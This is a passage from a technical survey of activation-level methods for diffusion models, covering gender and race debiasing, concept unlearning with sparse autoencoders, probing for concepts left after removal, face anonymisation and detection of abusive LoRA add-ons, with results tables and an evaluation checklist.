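The batch target mostly changes borderline faces. Individual targets push hardest on the faces that are most difficult to change, and in the team's experiments those faces often came out distorted.

Parihar's team measured bias with the fairness discrepancy, the straight-line distance between each group's average predicted share and an even split. For two groups, it equals √2 times the amount by which the larger share exceeds 50%. The table converts the scores for a face model into shares. The race test had only two categories, Black and white.

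| Method | Gender | Race | Glasses | FID, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 74% | 68% | 54.6 |
| Asyrp-style shift | 50% | 65% | 73% | 37.4 |
| Target for each picture | 58% | 63% | 58% | 51.5 |
| Target for the batch | 53% | 58% | 51% | 50.3 |

For gender, the Asyrp-style shift has the best balance and the best FID, yet its example pictures contain visible artefacts. The team calculated FID against a balanced set of photographs, so a method can lower its FID just by changing the mix of people, even if the individual pictures are no better.

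The fairness discrepancy has a similar weakness because it averages probabilities. If every face were so ambiguous that the classifier gave it a 50% chance of being female, the score would be a perfect 0. Counting the faces the classifier confidently assigns to each group would reveal this ambiguity.

### Scaling the features behind a bias

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, change only a few features. Their method, DiffLens, splits the bottleneck activations with a sparse autoencoder, then ranks the features by their effect on a classifier F that reads an attribute such as gender:

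score of feature i = (s_i − b_i) · average of ∂F/∂s_i on the way from b to s

Here, s holds the feature values for a picture, and b is a baseline, such as all zeros. The average matters because a confident classifier hardly responds to further changes. If a feature raises F from 0.5 to 0.998 along an S-shaped curve, the slope at the end is only about 0.0025, even though the feature caused the whole rise.

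DiffLens adds up the scores over 1,000 generated pictures and keeps the top 30 features. During generation, it multiplies them by a chosen factor, about 1.4 to 1.5 for gender and up to 5 for some racial groups. Like Surkov's team, it adds only the resulting change to the activations instead of decoding them.

Since the denoiser may not use the features that the classifier relies on, Shi's team judged the finished pictures. On the face model, they compared ways of choosing what to change:

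| What the method changes | Fairness discrepancy | FID | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.4 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.806 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.939 |
| Neurons with the highest scores | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features with the highest scores | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.948 |

The ranking accounts for most of the improvement in balance, and the sparse features for most of the preservation of the picture.

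The team also compared DiffLens with the two earlier methods on Stable Diffusion, using images of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The table converts the average discrepancies into the share of the largest group, assuming the other groups split the rest equally.

| Method | Gender (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Race (4 groups) | FID, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 33% | 25% | – |
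| Original | 90% | 95% | 73% | 120.1 |
| Li's vectors | 72% | 38% | 40% | 129.4 |
| Parihar's batch target | 66% | 75% | 72% | 151.7 |
| Retraining the model | 54% | 94% | 42% | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 53% | 37% | 60% | 112.8 |

DiffLens did best on gender and, by a narrow margin, on age, but clearly worse than Li's vectors on race. The set of professions tested may also make the vectors look weaker than a broader set would, because it includes nurses and receptionists, which were among the hardest cases in Li and colleagues' own tests.

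Generated images can also be evenly split by gender and still show stereotypes. Shi and colleagues found that the features behind gender included short hair, moustaches and a side pose. A method that produces more men by strengthening these features may give an even split but a narrower range of men. Researchers should therefore measure the variety within each group as well as its size.

### When the classifier is biased too

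All these results depend on a classifier, and its errors may differ between groups. Parihar and colleagues deliberately trained a race classifier on 10,000 pictures of white people and 1,000 of Black people. It correctly classified 99% of white faces but only 76% of Black women and 70% of Black men. Adding 9,000 generated Black faces to the training set raised its accuracy to 91% for both Black women and Black men.

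Suppose someone used the first classifier to check a generator that draws equal numbers of Black and white people. It would label about 27% of the Black people as white, so only 37% of all the people would be labeled Black. Adjusting the generator until the classifier labeled 50% as Black would raise the true share to about 68%.

Using the same classifier to train and test a method makes such errors harder to notice. On the face model, Shi's team used FairFace both to label the pictures for training the attribute classifier and to score the results. Parihar's team trained separate classifiers for scoring, but the race labels for both training and scoring came from CLIP. Checking a few hundred pictures by hand, with equal numbers from each predicted group, would give error rates for correcting the estimated share of each group.

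Even an accurate classifier can judge only appearance, because a generated person has no identity of their own. Shi's team acknowledges that its fixed categories leave out non-binary people and people of mixed race.

### Removing a concept

Li's team also learned vectors for avoiding unwanted content. To learn one that steers away from sexual content, they generated the training pictures with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which guides the model away from a word. On prompts that tend to produce sexual content, adding this vector reduced the share of pictures flagged by detectors from 37% to 22%. Learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it reduced the share only to 30%.

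On a wider set of 4,703 risky prompts, vectors against sexual and violent content reduced the share of images flagged from 41% to 27%. On ordinary captions, the FID rose from 14.1 to 16.0. Adding vectors for more categories reduced the flagged share further but damaged the images more.

*SAeUron* works on narrower concepts, such as a single artistic style or kind of object. It applies a sparse autoencoder to one decoder block for styles and another for objects. To select features for a concept, it compares their shares of the total activation at each step:

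score = share on pictures with the concept − share on other pictures

A feature that supplies 12% of the activation on cartoons and 1% on everything else scores 0.11. One that supplies 15% on cartoons and 14% on everything else scores only 0.01, because it isn't specific to cartoons. For objects, the method selects about two features per concept on average.

When a selected feature's activation is above its overall average, *SAeUron* multiplies that activation by a negative number γ and by the feature's average activation on the concept. If γ is −1 and the average on the concept is 2, an activation of 3 becomes −6. The method therefore pushes away from the concept instead of only switching the feature off.

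The UnlearnCanvas benchmark covers 50 styles and 20 objects. It uses classifiers to check whether the target style or object has disappeared, and whether pictures of other styles and objects are still recognisable. The competing methods ESD, SalUn and UCE change the model's weights.

| Target | Method | Target gone | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | *SAeUron* | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
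| Style | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Object | *SAeUron* | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Object | UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

*SAeUron* removes styles with little damage, but after it removes an object, the classifier fails to recognise the requested style in 23% of pictures. SalUn does better on all three measures for objects. UCE has a removal rate of 94%, but that means little alone, since a model that produced only noise would score 100%.

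*SAeUron* slows generation by about 10% and is less accurate on concepts missing from its autoencoder's training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that *SAeUron*'s unsupervised training can also spread one concept over several features, so removing the concept takes more computation. *SAEmnesia* trains the autoencoder with labels to avoid this.

### Checking whether the concept is still in the activations

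The benchmark evaluates only finished pictures. Suppose a layer outputs one number for "butterfly" and another for "flower", and a removal method stops the next layer from using the butterfly number. The pictures will contain no butterflies, but a probe on the earlier layer can still read that number perfectly.

Something similar must happen with *SAeUron*. At the first denoising step, everything computed before the edited block is the same as in the unmodified model, so a probe there would give the same reading. The information may also survive in features that the method doesn't select. In the unmodified model, a simple classifier could identify objects with accuracy well above chance from a few randomly chosen features, even in the pass with an empty prompt.

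A probe can test for this without generating the concept:

1. Collect harmless, labelled pictures with and without the concept, and add noise at several levels.
2. Run the original and modified denoisers on them with an empty prompt, so that the probe can't succeed by reading the concept's name.
3. Record activations before and after the edited layer.
4. Train a new probe for each model and layer, because an old probe may fail just because the activations have shifted.
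5. Compare the scores on held-out pictures with those from the noisy input and from a network with random weights.

The noisy picture itself contains the concept, so a probe might score above chance even on a model that had never learned to draw it. The best comparison would be a model trained without the concept, though few researchers can afford to train one. A score close to the original model's shows that the removal left the information easy to read, but not that the model can still draw the concept. A low score shows only that this kind of probe failed at this layer.

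### Replacing a face's identity

To protect privacy, an edit must remove a person's identity while keeping the rest of the photograph useful. *FLUID* finds a separate bottleneck shift for each photograph. One loss rewards distance from the original person in a face-recognition network, a second preserves 40 facial attributes, and a third penalises changes outside the face.

The table shows results on photographs of celebrities. Identity distance is 1 minus the similarity measured by three recognition networks that were not used in the optimisation. FAMS and FALCO are earlier methods. The curved edit keeps the length of the activations constant.

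| Method | Identity distance | Gender preserved | Age group preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FLUID*, straight edit | 0.845 | 88% | 69% |
| *FLUID*, curved edit | 0.802 | 91% | 69% |
| FAMS | 0.856 | 43% | 48% |
| FALCO | 0.499 | 92% | 66% |

*FLUID* changes identity almost as much as FAMS and preserves gender and age far better. The age score is less independent than the others because the network that measures age also guided the edits. In a blind test, 25 graduate students judged 38% of *FLUID*'s pictures to be altered, the lowest share for any method. The researchers had selected high-quality pictures from every method, so typical results may be easier to spot.

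A few faces may remain easy to match even if the average distance is large, so the average alone can't establish privacy. A stricter test would search for each altered face in a large gallery and report how often the search finds the right person.

### Judging an add-on without generating anything

People often adapt an open model with a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that specialises the model in a subject or style. Some offenders make LoRAs that generate child sexual abuse material. Websites that host LoRAs can't check for these by generating pictures, because even an attempt may be illegal.

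In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) instead classify an add-on from the adapted model's activations. They run the model on random noise without decoding any pictures, average its activations over the denoising steps and many noise samples, and give these averages to a linear classifier. The team never held the abuse material or the add-ons specialised in it, which stayed with authorised organisations.

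To check what the classifier learns, the team first used add-ons trained on ordinary pictures or adult pornography. A classifier based on the raw weights could often tell apart two add-ons trained on different sets of ordinary pictures, so it was partly recognising the dataset. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, a classifier based on activations could barely tell such pairs apart but still easily separated ordinary add-ons from pornographic ones. On SDXL, the activations also reflected the dataset to some extent.

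In the main test, the method detected every abuse-related add-on: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary add-ons for the first two models and 4.2% for FLUX.1. These samples are small, so the true detection rates could be lower. For example, detecting 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true rate as low as 85%, at 95% confidence.

False alarms matter more on a large website. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were harmful and the FLUX.1 rates applied, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flags would be correct, so the method is better suited to choosing files to investigate further than to blocking them automatically. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their results don't establish near-perfect detection in practice. The test covers only add-ons trained directly on the harmful category,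 not those that become harmful when combined.

### A checklist for a reported success

1. **Target rate.** Look for the rate before and after, the number of pictures, and results for each prompt. With 150 pictures, a share near 50% has a standard error of 4 points, so a difference between 50% and 53% means little. The judge should have played no part in building the method.

2. **Side effects.** Check other concepts, prompt matching, visible faults and variety within groups. FID needs a reference set whose mix of people doesn't favour one method.

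3. **Unseen prompts.** Li's team added "successful" to each profession. The average share of the larger gender rose from 59% to 62% with their vectors, but from 61% to 76% with UCE. Even with the vectors, carpenters went from 54% to 83%, so a good average doesn't guarantee that every prompt will work.

4. **A simple prompt change.** For bias, add "male" or "female" to the prompt at random. For removal, use a negative prompt. In Parihar's tests, Fair Diffusion, which adds weighted attribute words to the prompt, brought the larger gender's share among firefighters to 53%, compared with 57% for the batch target. For doctors, the batch target was slightly better, at 51% against 52%. On Li's risky prompts, a text-based safety method left 20% of pictures flagged, compared with 27% for the vectors, but using both reduced the share to 16%. An internal method that only matches a prompt change needs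 another advantage, such as working on models that take no text.
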